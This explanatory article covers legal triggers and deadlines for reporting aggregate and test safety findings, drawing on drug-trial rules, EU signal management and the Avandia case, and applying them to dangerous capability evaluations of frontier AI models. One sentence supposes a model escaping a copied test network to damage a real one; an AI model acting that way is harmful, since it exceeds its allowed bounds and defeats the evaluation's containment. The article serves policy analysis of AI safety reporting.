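# Deadlines and Triggers for Reporting Aggregate Safety Findings to Regulators

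## What a duty to report safety findings consists of

Many safety laws require a company to tell a public authority, within a fixed time, what it has learned about a danger. Hospitals report severe patient injuries, airlines report collisions, and drug companies report side effects. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, from nuclear power to healthcare, and found that mandatory reporting generally covers serious harm that has already happened.

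Companies often learn of a danger from a pattern across thousands of individually unremarkable records, or from a bad laboratory result while every product in use still works. Whether they must report such a finding depends on how the law words a few parts of the reporting duty. The wording matters a good deal for frontier developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, because much of what they know about the harm a model could do comes from tests.

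### The parts of a duty

Suppose a country adopts this rule for electric kettles:

> A manufacturer that has reason to believe that one of its kettles could seriously injure a user must notify the product safety authority within ten days. It must send the results of its investigation as soon as it has them. A manufacturer that fails to notify is liable to a fine. A notification is not an admission that the kettle is defective.

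For a consumer product such as a kettle, the duty to report falls on the manufacturer. The retailer has no such duty, though it may well hear of a problem first. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. In US drug trials, the duty falls on the sponsor, the company or person legally responsible for the trial. In *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials*, Sherman and Woodcock (2011), then officials of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explain that this is because a doctor running the trial at one site often has no timely access to the rest of the data.

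The *trigger* is the condition that requires the company to report a piece of information, here that a kettle could seriously injure a user. Small gaps in a trigger can have large effects. Some US state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report thefts of such data even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a 2023 study by Kesari that Wei and Heim summarise. Vague wording also makes it easier for companies to avoid reporting. Car manufacturers under investigation by the US road safety regulator denied that the faults in question were related to safety, and one of them later recalled cars for those same faults.

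The phrase "has reason to believe" sets how sure the manufacturer has to be. Under the loosest standard, a suspicion is enough. A stricter one requires a reasonable belief, meaning one that the evidence would lead a sensible person to share. The strictest requires a determination, which is the company's formal conclusion that the trigger applies. The US rule for trials of investigational new drugs (INDs), *IND safety reporting* in the government's online code (eCFR), requires only a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused the harm, which it defines as evidence to suggest a causal relationship. A low standard produces earlier reports, many of which turn out to be false alarms. A high standard produces fewer reports, but requiring a determination also gives the company some control over when its duty begins, because the company decides when to make one.

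The *clock* is the time allowed, together with the event that starts it. A ten-day deadline that runs from the first complaint may fall half a year before one that runs from the engineers' final conclusion. A short clock is easier to meet when the rule also provides for follow-up, as the kettle rule does, because the manufacturer can send a first notice with few details and report the cause later. Wei and Heim think such a phased duty may suit severe AI incidents, because an early notice lets officials judge whether they need to respond while the company is still investigating.

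The kettle report goes to a regulator, which can act on it. Other systems send reports to a body without that power. US aviation workers, for example, can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by the space agency NASA, which removes identifying details. With certain exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use those reports in enforcement. This is a *safe harbour*, a legal promise not to use a report against whoever made it, within stated limits. Wei and Heim count the promise among the reasons for the system's success (over two million reports since 1975), though a railway system modelled on it attracted only 23 of 800 companies. The kettle rule combines a weaker protection, the clause about admissions, with a fine. A fine helps enforce the duty to report but also gives anyone who fears it a reason to keep quiet, and few real systems try both to learn from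 mistakes and to punish them.

### Three kinds of trigger

A *single event* is the simplest trigger. If a handle snaps off and boiling water scalds a child, the manufacturer sends an individual case report about that accident.

An *aggregate finding* is a conclusion that many events or measurements support together but none would support alone. Suppose the kettle has scalded nobody, but the warranty department notices that owners return the new model for a wobbly handle three times as often as they returned the old one. The higher return rate suggests a bad weld, even though each wobbly handle on its own is a nuisance.

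A *test finding* is a result from a study, simulation, calculation or evaluation that indicates a danger before any harm has occurred. For example, a machine in the manufacturer's laboratory is set to lift and tilt a full kettle ten thousand times, and the handle comes off on the six-thousandth lift.

The kettle rule covers all of these because it applies to what a kettle *could* do. If it instead began "a manufacturer whose kettle has injured a user", it would not cover the warranty figures or the laboratory result. A finding can also be both a test finding and an aggregate finding. If the laboratory runs forty kettles and seven lose their handles, the result is a test finding because nobody was hurt, and an aggregate finding because the danger shows in the proportion that failed.

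### One heart attack and fifty

A regulator can receive every individual case report and still miss a pattern that appears only when the reports are analyzed together. Sherman and Woodcock describe a medical example, a single heart attack in a drug trial of elderly patients. Nobody can tell from it whether the drug played any part, because old people have heart attacks anyway. FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021), a draft guidance for companies that the agency made final in December 2025, uses the word "anticipated" for events that would occur in the trial population without the drug. One or a few such events will generally not count as a suspected reaction.

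In a hypothetical trial, a company enrols 4,000 people over seventy and gives half of them a new arthritis drug and the other half a placebo. The first heart attack occurs in the second month, in a man taking the drug. Even if the drug is harmless, there is a 50% chance that the first heart attack will occur in the drug group, so this one is almost no evidence that the drug causes harm.

Seven of the first ten heart attacks occur in the drug group. A harmless drug would produce seven or more about one time in six, as often as ten coin tosses give seven or more heads. Of the first 20 heart attacks, 15 occur in the drug group, and a harmless drug would produce 15 or more about one time in fifty. By the end of the trial there have been 50 heart attacks, 38 in the drug group and 12 in the placebo group. A harmless drug would produce 38 or more about once in 6,500 trials. On these figures the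 drug roughly triples the risk, but each of the 38 case reports, read alone, is as uninformative as the one about the man in the second month.

The finding here depends more on the comparison between the two groups than on the number of heart attacks. Fifty heart attacks split 25 and 25 would alarm nobody, so someone has to compare the groups before the reports amount to a finding. The finding also has no definite date. A cautious company might have raised the alarm at twenty heart attacks and a sceptical one at forty. The sceptical company would have a reason to wait, because a company that watches fifty kinds of illness at once should expect about one of them to reach a one-in-fifty imbalance by chance.

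Some events are informative even as single cases. Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, is rare and known to be strongly linked to drugs, so Sherman and Woodcock treat one case as enough to report. They objected that in the past sponsors had also reported heart attacks one at a time, without context, and in numbers that could distract the agency from genuine problems. On that view, a good aggregate trigger partly replaces individual case reports.

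### Expedited and periodic reports

An *expedited report* is due within hours or days of a trigger, while a *periodic report* is due on a calendar schedule, whether or not anything alarming has been found.

Drug regulation relies on both expedited and periodic reports. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (Bernaus and Bournissen, 2026) compares the authorities of Canada, the United States, the European Union, Japan and China. It describes expedited reports on individual cases as a way to warn quickly of new or unusually severe reactions, and periodic reports as a way to put all the accumulated data in context. All five authorities allow seven days to report an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction in a trial if the drug is the suspected cause. Deadlines for medicines already on sale vary more. China allows 24 hours to report a death, and the EU allows 90 days to report a reaction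 that is not serious. Periodic reports are typically due once a year.

Suppose the arthritis company spots its 38-to-12 split a month after filing the annual report. If the law requires expedited reports only for individual cases, the company could wait eleven months before telling the regulator. A law can prevent this delay by requiring expedited reports of aggregate findings too. The US drug-trial rule does this, with a limit of fifteen days.

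### Dangerous capability evaluations

A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says developers should report capabilities including weapons development, deception or manipulation, and cyber and biological abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses.

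To test a model's hacking ability, evaluators might build a copy of a company network, plant a file on its best-protected machine, and give the model an intruder's tools to see whether it can get the file. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so they repeat the attempt many times and calculate a success rate, say 30 out of 100. Other evaluations measure how much a model helps people. One group of volunteers works on a task with the model, another works on it with only an internet search, and the evaluators compare the share of each group that finishes. Like the arthritis trial, this kind of evaluation uses a control group and measures a difference in rates.

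Neither result is an incident in the usual sense. Wei and Heim define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have caused it (a near miss). They distinguish it from an issue, which is a hazardous condition of the system that can lead to incidents. A model's ability to break into networks is an issue in this sense, whether or not anyone has used it. Kolt and colleagues also list evaluation results and evidence of dangerous capabilities separately from harms and near misses. They note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from deployed systems. A test can become an incident if the model gets out of the copied network and damages a real one. But an evaluation ordinarily produces a test finding, which is also an aggregate finding if it is a success rate.

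Such a rate is harder to interpret than a report of a scalded child. A low rate may still be serious. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of twenty and an attacker can try fifty times, the chance of at least one success is about 92%, provided the attempts are independent. The evaluators may also have underestimated the model, since better tools or more patient prompting could raise its score. But the measured rate also has a margin of error. Thirty successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 40%. If a developer had set its *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability chosen in advance at which it must act, at a true success rate of 25%, it could fairly say that it has not yet determined whether the model exceeds the threshold. A duty that begins with reasonable suspicion would require the developer to report now, while one that begins with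 a determination would let it run another thousand attempts first.

A law that covers only incidents would not require this developer to report the finding, however high the rate, as long as nothing had gone wrong outside the test. The question is therefore which existing rules, in any industry, require a finding like this to be reported, and how quickly.

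## Drug trials: when combined data must be reported within 15 days

In US trials of investigational new drugs, the 15-day reporting limit for single cases also applies to patterns in combined data and to laboratory results. This rule, section 312.32 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to the sponsor of any trial under an IND, the application a company files before it gives an unapproved drug to people. Other rules apply once the drug is on sale. FDA rewrote section 312.32 in 2010 and has continued to explain it to sponsors since then. Sponsors have to examine combined data to find these patterns, but doing so can compromise the trial.

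### What a sponsor has to report

Paragraph (c)(1) of the eCFR text requires the sponsor to notify FDA and all participating investigators (the doctors who run the trial at each site) of "potential serious risks, from clinical trials or any other source". It lists what qualifies in four numbered items.

Item (i) covers a suspected adverse reaction that is both serious and unexpected. A reaction is serious if it results in death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity or a birth defect, or if it may need treatment to prevent one of these. It is unexpected if the investigator brochure, the sponsor's summary of what it knows about the drug, omits it or lists it in a milder or vaguer form. For example, death of liver tissue is unexpected if the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes. A reaction that the brochure links to the drug's class, but not to the drug itself,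 is also unexpected.

The sponsor also needs evidence suggesting that the drug caused the event, and item (i) gives three examples. (A) is a single case of a rare event that drugs are known to cause, such as Stevens–Johnson syndrome or a sudden swelling under the skin. (B) is one or more cases of an event that drugs do not commonly cause but that few people in the trial would otherwise suffer, such as a ruptured tendon. For (B), timing can suggest that the drug was the cause. Prometrika's *Final FDA Guidance Documents on Safety Reporting*, a consultancy's account of FDA's latest advice, mentions an event that begins when the patient takes the drug or returns when the patient takes it again.

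Example (C) deals with anticipated events, like the heart attacks in the arthritis trial. The evidence is an aggregate analysis in which the events occur more often in the group taking the drug than in a control group. The control group can be concurrent, like the placebo patients in the same trial, or historical, like similar patients from earlier years. A historical control gives the sponsor a comparison when every patient in the trial takes the drug. The rule does not specify how much more often the events must occur or how confident the sponsor must be that the difference is real. But an event is not reportable under item (i) without evidence of a causal link.

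Item (iv) applies to serious reactions already listed in the brochure or the protocol, the trial's written plan. Because these reactions are no longer unexpected, item (i) does not cover them, but the sponsor must report any "clinically important increase" in their rate. Suppose the brochure gives the rate of serious liver injury as one patient in 200, but the rate in the trial so far is one in 50. Serious liver injury is then four times as common as doctors and patients have been told, although no single case would be unexpected. FDA says that example (C) and item (iv) are the two provisions that require a sponsor to assess aggregate data from its own trials.

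Item (ii) covers findings from epidemiological studies, pooled analyses of several studies and other clinical trials, if they suggest a significant risk to people taking the drug. It doesn't matter who ran the study, so a company may have to report findings from a university's paper. Under item (iii), findings from animal or laboratory tests are enough on their own to require a report if they suggest such a risk. Examples are signs that the drug causes mutations, birth defects or cancer, or that it damages an organ at or near the dose people will receive. Most drugs harm some organ at a high enough dose, so the dose condition excludes many results that are of little concern.

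As a rough test, a finding is reportable under items (ii) and (iii) if it would ordinarily lead the sponsor to make a safety-related change to the protocol, consent form, brochure or conduct of the trial. For example, a sponsor that adds a consent-form warning about birth defects in rats would have difficulty arguing that the rat study suggested no significant risk.

Each report must also list the sponsor's earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new reaction in light of them. If FDA asks for more data, the sponsor must supply them within 15 days.

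### Fifteen days from a decision, seven from receipt

A sponsor must send its report as soon as possible, and no later than 15 calendar days after it *determines* that the information qualifies. For an unexpected fatal or life-threatening suspected reaction, the limit is seven calendar days from the day the sponsor first *receives* the information.

Suppose a trial patient ruptures a tendon on 1 March. Her doctor has to tell the sponsor immediately. FDA takes that to mean within about one calendar day, according to OncoDaily's *FDA Final Guidances on Clinical Trial Safety Reporting*. The sponsor hears on 2 March, its physicians conclude on 9 March that the drug may be responsible, and the report is due by 24 March. If she had instead died of liver failure, the report would have been due by 9 March, so the sponsor would have had to judge the cause within a week of hearing about it.

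Before 2010 the 15 days also ran from initial receipt. FDA's web page *IND Application Reporting* still describes the limit that way, but the regulation is binding and the summary page is not. The newer wording suits aggregate findings better because a sponsor receives a report of a ruptured tendon on a particular day, but has to find a 38-to-12 split by analyzing the combined data.

Because the 15 days run from the sponsor's determination, a sponsor could compare its groups in June, reach a determination on 10 September and still report on time on 25 September. The rule requires prompt review of all safety information and prompt investigation, but it doesn't specify how often a sponsor must analyse its combined data, and a sponsor that seldom compares the groups will have few occasions to make a determination. The rule also sets no limit on how long a sponsor may deliberate.

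FDA uses a much less selective rule for bioequivalence studies that are exempt from the IND requirements. These studies check whether one version of a drug reaches the bloodstream in the same way as another. According to OncoDaily, whoever runs the study must report every serious adverse event, whatever the cause, within 15 days of becoming aware of it. This is workable because the studies are usually small and the volunteers usually healthy. In a trial of 4,000 people over seventy, the same rule would overwhelm the agency with reports.

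### Sponsors kept sending single cases

A main purpose of the 2010 rule was to reduce the number of single-case reports. The *Safety Reporting Meeting Summary* (2021) from CTTI, a partnership that FDA and Duke University founded to improve trials, says the rule clarified that sponsors should not send expedited reports of individual events when there is little reason to think the drug caused them. The rule took effect on 28 March 2011. In December 2012 FDA issued guidance, *Safety Reporting Requirements for INDs and BA/BE Studies*, which included advice on writing up a pattern. According to Outsourced Pharma's summary, *FDA's December 2012 Guidance On IND And BA/BE Reporting*, the sponsor should send a narrative that describes the databases it used, how it reached its conclusion, who reviewed the analysis, and what it plans to change or analyse next. The sponsor should also attach a form for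 every individual case the narrative mentions, including any it had already sent.

Jonathan Jarow, a senior medical adviser at FDA, and colleagues then checked whether the reports had improved. In a random sample of 160 expedited reports that FDA's cancer and blood-disease office received in 2015, they judged 22, or 14%, to be informative, according to the abstract reproduced by the French Institut national du cancer (2016). The other 86% were uninformative or did not meet FDA's criteria for submission, according to *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff. From 2006 to 2014, the office received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year. The number of reports per IND seems to have risen slightly after the new rule.

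With a sample of 160, the true share of informative reports was probably between 9% and 20%. Even at the top of that range, most reports would be uninformative. If the share was also 14% in an average earlier year, the office was receiving about 15,000 uninformative reports a year, or about 60 every working day. Other FDA offices may have received a higher share of informative reports, because cancer patients are very ill and many die or go into hospital for reasons unconnected with the drug. Jarow and colleagues examined only the reports that sponsors had sent, so they could not count the patterns that sponsors had failed to notice or report.

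Jarow complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often, in the words of Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*. His FDA colleague Robert Temple was more sympathetic. In WCG's *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA on the Final IND Safety Reporting* (2022), an interview published by a company that runs ethics boards for trials, he attributed some of the excess to anxiety about failing to report something. He thought the main reason was that the analysis is hard, especially for a small company with no safety experts. Both explanations are plausible. A sponsor only has to fill in a form to send an unnecessary report, but it could face serious consequences for omitting a necessary one. Forwarding a single case is also easier than analyzing combined data, because it takes no statistics.

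### Comparing the groups without spoiling the trial

Most large drug trials use *blinding*, which means concealing who received the drug and who received the comparison treatment. Doctors who know a patient is on the new drug may examine her more closely or record her symptoms differently, and patients who learn they are on placebo may drop out. A sponsor that knows the interim results may be tempted to adjust the trial. But an aggregate analysis under example (C) compares the groups, so somebody has to know which group each participant is in.

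The conflict is worst when the serious event is also the trial's endpoint. In a trial of whether a heart drug prevents deaths, counting the deaths in each group reveals the result early. The rule therefore ordinarily exempts such endpoints from expedited reporting, and the sponsor reports them as the protocol specifies. The sponsor must still send an expedited report of an individual death if evidence from that case suggests the drug caused it, as with a fatal allergic reaction. If the drug raised overall mortality, FDA would not normally learn of it through a 15-day report. Patients in such a trial depend on the data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts who see the unblinded results during the trial.

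In December 2015 FDA published draft guidance, *Safety Assessment for IND Safety Reporting*, aimed mainly at sponsors with several trials of the same drug. It recommended that they set up a safety assessment committee to review the accumulating data across the programme. The committee "should regularly perform unblinded comparisons of rates across treatment groups" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA Offers Draft Guidance on IND Safety Reporting*). The comparisons would cover two lists of serious events: those the sponsor had predicted for the study population and those already known as reactions to the drug.

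Sponsors objected that many of their trials already had a data monitoring committee, and FDA was now recommending another body with overlapping work. Regular unblinding also lets more people know how a trial is going, which increases the risk of leaks. FDA withdrew the draft in June 2021 and issued a new one, which RAPS's *FDA releases new draft guidance on sponsor role for safety reporting requirements* describes as a response to the feedback. The new draft let sponsors choose who would review the combined data. The law firm Hogan Lovells welcomed the greater leeway in *New FDA guidance lays out clinical trial sponsor safety reporting requirements* but observed that the agency was still promoting unblinding.

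The 2021 draft also developed the idea of a safety surveillance plan, written in advance. Paul Hastings' *Updated FDA Guidance on Sponsor Responsibilities for IND Safety Assessments* lists the plan's elements, including the anticipated events that the sponsor will not report individually (even if the trial doctor thinks the drug caused them), when the sponsor will review the whole database, and the controls on who sees unblinded data. The sponsor can use graphs or tables as well as statistical tests for the review. Listing anticipated events beforehand matters because a sponsor could otherwise avoid reporting strokes, for example, by calling them "anticipated" after several had occurred. *Reducing Uninformative IND Safety Reports* (Bonomi, Stuccio and colleagues, 2020) provides a shared list for lung cancer so that each company does not have to create its own.

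The 2021 draft offered sponsors two approaches to the analysis. In one, a data monitoring committee, or a small team separate from the people running the trial, compares the groups' counts of each anticipated event at regular intervals, while everyone else stays blinded.

The alternative keeps everyone blind for as long as possible. Before the trial begins, the sponsor uses earlier trials or medical records to predict how often each anticipated event will occur among all patients combined, and sets a higher rate as a threshold. During the trial, its staff count events without knowing which treatment each patient received. Someone unblinds the data for an event and compares the groups only if the pooled rate exceeds the threshold.

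### An invented trial with 80 strokes

Suppose a company gives a new diabetes drug to 1,500 elderly patients and a placebo to another 1,500. From earlier trials it predicts that 2% of them would have a stroke during the study in any case, which makes 60 strokes. It sets its alarm at 80. (The trial and all its figures are invented.)

The trial reaches 80 strokes. Under a Poisson model, the standard model of how counts of independent events vary around their average, a true average of 60 would produce 80 or more strokes about 0.8% of the time. Something is probably wrong, but it may only be that the prediction was too low, perhaps because these patients were sicker than those in the earlier trials. The company's safety team unblinds the stroke cases to find out.

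If the strokes split 40 and 40 between drug and placebo, the drug has had no visible effect and the prediction was too low. The company has no evidence of a causal relationship and nothing to report under example (C). If they split 55 on the drug and 25 on placebo, the drug seems to have more than doubled the risk. If the drug were harmless, 55 or more of the 80 strokes would fall in the drug group in only about one in 1,900 trials. Assuming the brochure does not already list strokes, the company now has a serious and unexpected suspected reaction, which it must report within 15 days of reaching that conclusion.

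The pooled count can miss an increase in risk, as the bottom row of this table shows. The patients were healthier than the company predicted, and only 40 of them would have had a stroke without the drug. The drug doubled the risk in the group that took it, which brought the total to the expected 60.

| Strokes on drug | Strokes on placebo | Total | Does the alarm at 80 go off? | Chance of at least this excess on the drug, if it is harmless |
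|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 80 | Yes | More than half |
| 55 | 25 | 80 | Yes | About 1 in 1,900 |
| 40 | 20 | 60 | No | About 1 in 150 |

A direct comparison of the groups would have detected that 40-to-20 split. The pooled method is therefore only as reliable as the sponsor's forecast. It works best for common events in well-studied patient populations, and a sponsor that wanted to avoid alarms could forecast more events than it expected.

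Even when the forecast is right, a lower alarm level catches more harmful drugs but also causes more false alarms. With the alarm at 80, a drug that doubles the risk of stroke would set it off about 87% of the time, but one that raises the risk by half would do so only about 30% of the time. Lowering the alarm to 70 catches the weaker effect about 73% of the time, but a harmless drug then sets it off in 11% of trials instead of 0.8%. One argument for a low level is that a false alarm at this stage does fairly little harm, because a few people unblind one kind of event, find nothing and carry on.

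Direct comparison has its own statistical problem because reviewers look at the data many times. Suppose they raise an alarm whenever the two groups differ by more than chance alone would produce 5% of the time. For a harmless drug, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% with one look, about 14% with five looks at equal intervals as the data build up, 19% with ten, and about 25% with twenty. The chance rises by less than 5 percentage points per look because each look includes the data from the previous ones. These figures are for a single kind of event, and a real surveillance plan may track dozens.

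The usual remedy is to use a stricter test at each look. A team planning five looks can hold the overall chance of a false alarm to 5% if it reacts only to differences that would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time. But a stricter test takes longer to detect a drug that does cause strokes, and the rule requires only evidence to suggest a causal relationship, so a sponsor need not wait for statistical significance. A safety team facing 27 strokes against 15 has to use its judgement, weighing whether the drug could plausibly cause strokes, whether earlier trials showed signs of it, and whether something else the patients have in common could explain the strokes.

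### The final guidance of December 2025

FDA issued the final version in December 2025, ten years after the first draft on aggregate analysis, and withdrew the 2012 guidance. According to its Federal Register notice (2025), FDA changed the 2021 draft by revising the recommended approaches to aggregate analysis "to reduce the need for unblinding", adding considerations for small programmes and rare diseases, updating the instructions for electronic submission, and making editorial changes. FDA's position on unblinding had therefore changed considerably since 2015, when it recommended regular unblinded comparisons as the normal method.

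Small programmes and rare diseases need a different approach because they provide too little data for the methods above. If a trial of 40 patients produces three serious infections, all three would be in the drug group one time in eight even if the drug were harmless. With five infections, all five would still be in the drug group about one time in thirty. The pooled method doesn't solve this, because for many rare diseases nobody knows how often patients have strokes or infections without treatment, which leaves no sound basis for a forecast. The sponsor has to rely more on the medical details of each case, evidence that the 2010 rule had tried to make less central.

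When a sponsor finds a pattern in the combined data, FDA's final guidance recommends sending investigators only a summary of the finding, so that doctors still treating patients in the trial don't see the unblinded case records. Prometrika reports that aggregate findings go to the drug's IND file, whereas single cases go to FDA's adverse event database. For a single case, such as one of Stevens–Johnson syndrome, the sponsor should break the blind for that patient before reporting. If the patient was on placebo, the sponsor does not need to report the case.

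None of this advice is binding. The blog post *FDA guidance "Sponsor Responsibilities"* (On Biostatistics, 2025), written for trial statisticians, calls the safety surveillance plan mandatory, but FDA's guidance includes its usual statement that sponsors may take another approach if it satisfies the law. Sponsors must follow the 2010 rule, which requires them to review safety information promptly and report what qualifies. Lacking a plan does not itself break any rule, but a sponsor without one may find it hard to show that it reviewed anything promptly.

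A companion guidance for investigators increases the burden of each unnecessary report. WCG's *How Should Sponsors, Investigators, and IRBs Navigate the FDA's Updated IND Safety* explains that FDA now treats every IND safety report as an unanticipated problem that must also go to the trial's ethics board. One contractor told WCG that it had previously forwarded these reports only when they led to a change in the study. WCG's boards now expect all of them within five calendar days. If sponsors keep reporting as they did in 2015, most of what the boards receive will be uninformative too.

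### Europe asks for every case

European regulators prefer to receive all individual reports of suspected, unexpected and serious reactions, whether the sponsor or the investigator suspected the drug. According to Ball's *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide*, they worry that the sponsor, the regulators themselves, or both might miss a signal. Their position follows a 1995 international guideline, ICH E2A, under which suspicion by either the sponsor or the investigator is enough. FDA leaves the decision to the sponsor alone.

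If a man over seventy has a heart attack two months into a trial and his doctor thinks the drug caused it, the sponsor must report the case to the European authorities even if it disagrees. In the United States, the sponsor should count the heart attack and wait to compare the drug and placebo groups. The European practice guards against a sponsor that is careless or slow to suspect its own product, but it is worse at finding patterns because reports of suspected reactions to the drug include no matching count from the placebo group.

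Sponsors in the EU must report more than single cases. Article 53 of the Clinical Trials Regulation (536/2014) also requires them to report other unexpected events that alter the trial's balance of benefit and risk. The 15-day deadline runs from when the sponsor becomes aware of the event, not from when it makes a determination. Trial staff in Europe are used to counting this way. The protocol of a Dutch bowel cancer trial, *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, requires its coordinators to report fatal or life-threatening events to the ethics committee within seven days "of first knowledge", and other serious events within fifteen.

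A company running one trial on both continents therefore has to report a case in Europe that FDA would prefer not to receive, and Ball notes that the regulators may examine different data from the same trial. The simplest policy for such a company is to send every case to every regulator, which probably accounts for some of the reports that Jarow's team was reading. Ball would like the other authorities to adopt FDA's category of anticipated events. The 1995 guideline already calls for an expedited report when a known serious reaction becomes markedly more frequent, but Ball points out that the international guidelines have offered only high-level principles for detecting such an increase while a trial is still blinded.

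## Products on sale: reports triggered by trends and counts

During a trial, the sponsor knows how many people took the drug and can compare them with a control group. Once the drug is on sale, the company has no control group, estimates the number of users from sales, and hears about a side effect only if a doctor or patient reports it. Makers of medical devices, cars and household goods face similar problems. Under some laws, the company judges whether a rise in complaints is significant. Other laws set in advance the count that triggers a report, or require companies to submit their counts for the regulator to analyze.

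### The doubling rule that FDA revoked

In 1985 FDA began to require expedited reports when a known side effect of a marketed drug became more common. Companies counted the reports of serious reactions already on the label, adjusted the counts for how much of the drug people were using, and compared them with the previous reporting interval. FDA suggested total prescriptions as a measure of use and required the comparison at least as often as the company filed its periodic reports. If a company found that the adjusted figure had at least doubled, it had to tell FDA within 15 working days of that finding. The same rule applied to reports that a drug had failed to work.

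FDA wanted to catch harm that arises when doctors change how they use a drug. Suppose a painkiller's label warns of stomach bleeding, and the company receives 40 reports of bleeding in one quarter. Doctors then start prescribing the drug alongside a blood thinner, and the company receives 90 reports the next quarter, though sales haven't changed. None of the 90 cases needs its own expedited report, because the label already mentions bleeding, but the doubling rule would have required the company to report the increase.

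FDA's *Postmarketing Expedited Adverse Experience Reporting for Human Drug and Licensed Biological Products* (1997) gives three reasons for abandoning the rule. The reports had rarely led to regulatory action, and in the few cases where they played a part, FDA could have found the problem in other reports it already required. The rates were also unreliable, because doctors don't report every reaction and may report one months late, and because companies knew how much of a drug they had made or sold but not how many people had taken it. Finally, international guidelines already called for companies to use their periodic reports to discuss any rise in known reactions. All five comments on the proposal supported it.

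The notice doesn't say how many reports FDA had received or how many had led to action. It also doesn't establish that the other reports would have revealed the problems as early. But the rule also relied on a poor statistical test, a doubling of the count. If a company receives an average of five reports of some reaction per interval, and nothing about the drug changes, the count will at least double from one interval to the next about 18% of the time. A company tracking fifty such reactions would raise about nine false alarms per interval. For common reactions, the test can miss real increases. If sales are steady, chance alone would produce a rise from 300 reports to 450 less than once in ten million comparisons, but the rule would not flag that rise because it falls short of a doubling.

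In its 2010 rule for trials, FDA revived a similar trigger, a "clinically important increase" in the rate of a known reaction. The two decisions are consistent because rates are much more reliable in a trial than after a drug goes on sale. For drugs on sale, companies now describe such increases in their periodic reports, which are due quarterly for the first three years after approval and annually after that.

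### Signals in the European Union

EU medicines regulators organise this work around the *signal*, which is information suggesting that a medicine may have an unknown side effect, or that a known one has changed, for example by becoming more frequent. The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out the process. It begins with detection, in which companies and regulators search studies, journals and databases of suspected reactions, including the EU's own, EudraVigilance.

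One common detection method compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction with the share for other drugs, so it works even when the number of users is unknown. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 reports about one drug mention pancreatitis, compared with 5 in every 1,000 reports about other drugs. Pancreatitis then makes up six times the expected share of the drug's reports. This doesn't show that the drug causes pancreatitis, since a newspaper story might have prompted doctors to report it. EMA accepts that some imbalances need no further investigation and that the method will miss some real signals.

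In the next step, validation, a reviewer decides whether the evidence justifies further analysis. The reviewer removes duplicate reports and checks, for example, whether the reaction tends to begin soon after the first dose, stop when the patient stops the drug, and get worse at higher doses. A validated signal may still turn out to be false when the company looks at all the available data.

If the matter is urgent, the company should notify EMA and the national regulators of an *emerging safety issue* within three working days of establishing that the issue meets the definition. EMA's examples include an unexpectedly high rate of fatal or life-threatening events in a study, which is an aggregate finding. The definition covers issues that the company itself considers to need urgent attention, so the company decides both whether the trigger applies and when the three days begin. EMA also tells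 companies not to overload the system with less urgent information. The three-day limit is guidance, but EU law requires companies to tell regulators of any new information that might affect a medicine's authorisation.

In 2012 the EU adopted a stricter rule requiring companies to inform regulators "forthwith" when they found and validated a new signal in EudraVigilance. The rule never took full effect. According to EMA's *Signal management*, the European Commission agreed to try it first in a pilot, which began in February 2018 and covered a limited list of substances. The list had about 300 substances, according to Citeline's *EU Safety Signal Detection Pilot Extended Again*. By the pilot's second extension, companies had sent in few signals, and regulators had considered only one worth evaluating.

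The Commission deleted the duty in August 2025. EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) explains that companies no longer send regulators a separate notice of each validated signal. They must still use EudraVigilance alongside their other data. The amendment also removed companies from the clause on continuous monitoring of the database, so that clause now applies only to EMA and the national authorities. Savvaidou's *Impact of the EudraVigilance Signal Detection Pilot termination by MAHs* (2025) gives the old and new wording.

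According to EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), a company currently reports emerging safety issues in writing, applies to change the product information if the evidence warrants it, and presents its validated signals in the *periodic safety update report*. This report uses all the data so far to evaluate the medicine's benefits and risks. By default it is due every six months for a medicine's first two years on sale, yearly for the next two, and every three years after that, though EMA sets different dates for many substances. A validated signal about an old medicine could therefore go unreported for a long time if the company thinks it is neither urgent nor strong enough to justify changing the label. Once EMA's safety committee takes up a signal and asks for more data, the company usually has two months to reply, and the committee then has another 60 days to assess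 the reply.

The EU therefore reached much the same position in 2025 as FDA had in 1997. Both had required quick reports of patterns in data from marketed drugs, received little they could use, and decided to rely on periodic reports instead. This makes it important that those periodic reports are complete.

### Avandia: studies missing from the periodic reports

In July 2012 GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) agreed to plead guilty to failing to report safety data to FDA about Avandia, a diabetes drug it began selling in 1999. According to the US Department of Justice, between 2001 and 2007 the company left data out of the periodic and annual reports that FDA uses to check that a drug is still safe and to spot trends. The missing data concerned certain studies conducted after the drug went on sale, and two more that GSK did because European regulators were worried about the drug's effect on the heart.

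GSK paid a criminal fine of about $243 million on this charge. The fine was part of a $3 billion settlement, which also covered the illegal promotion of several other drugs.

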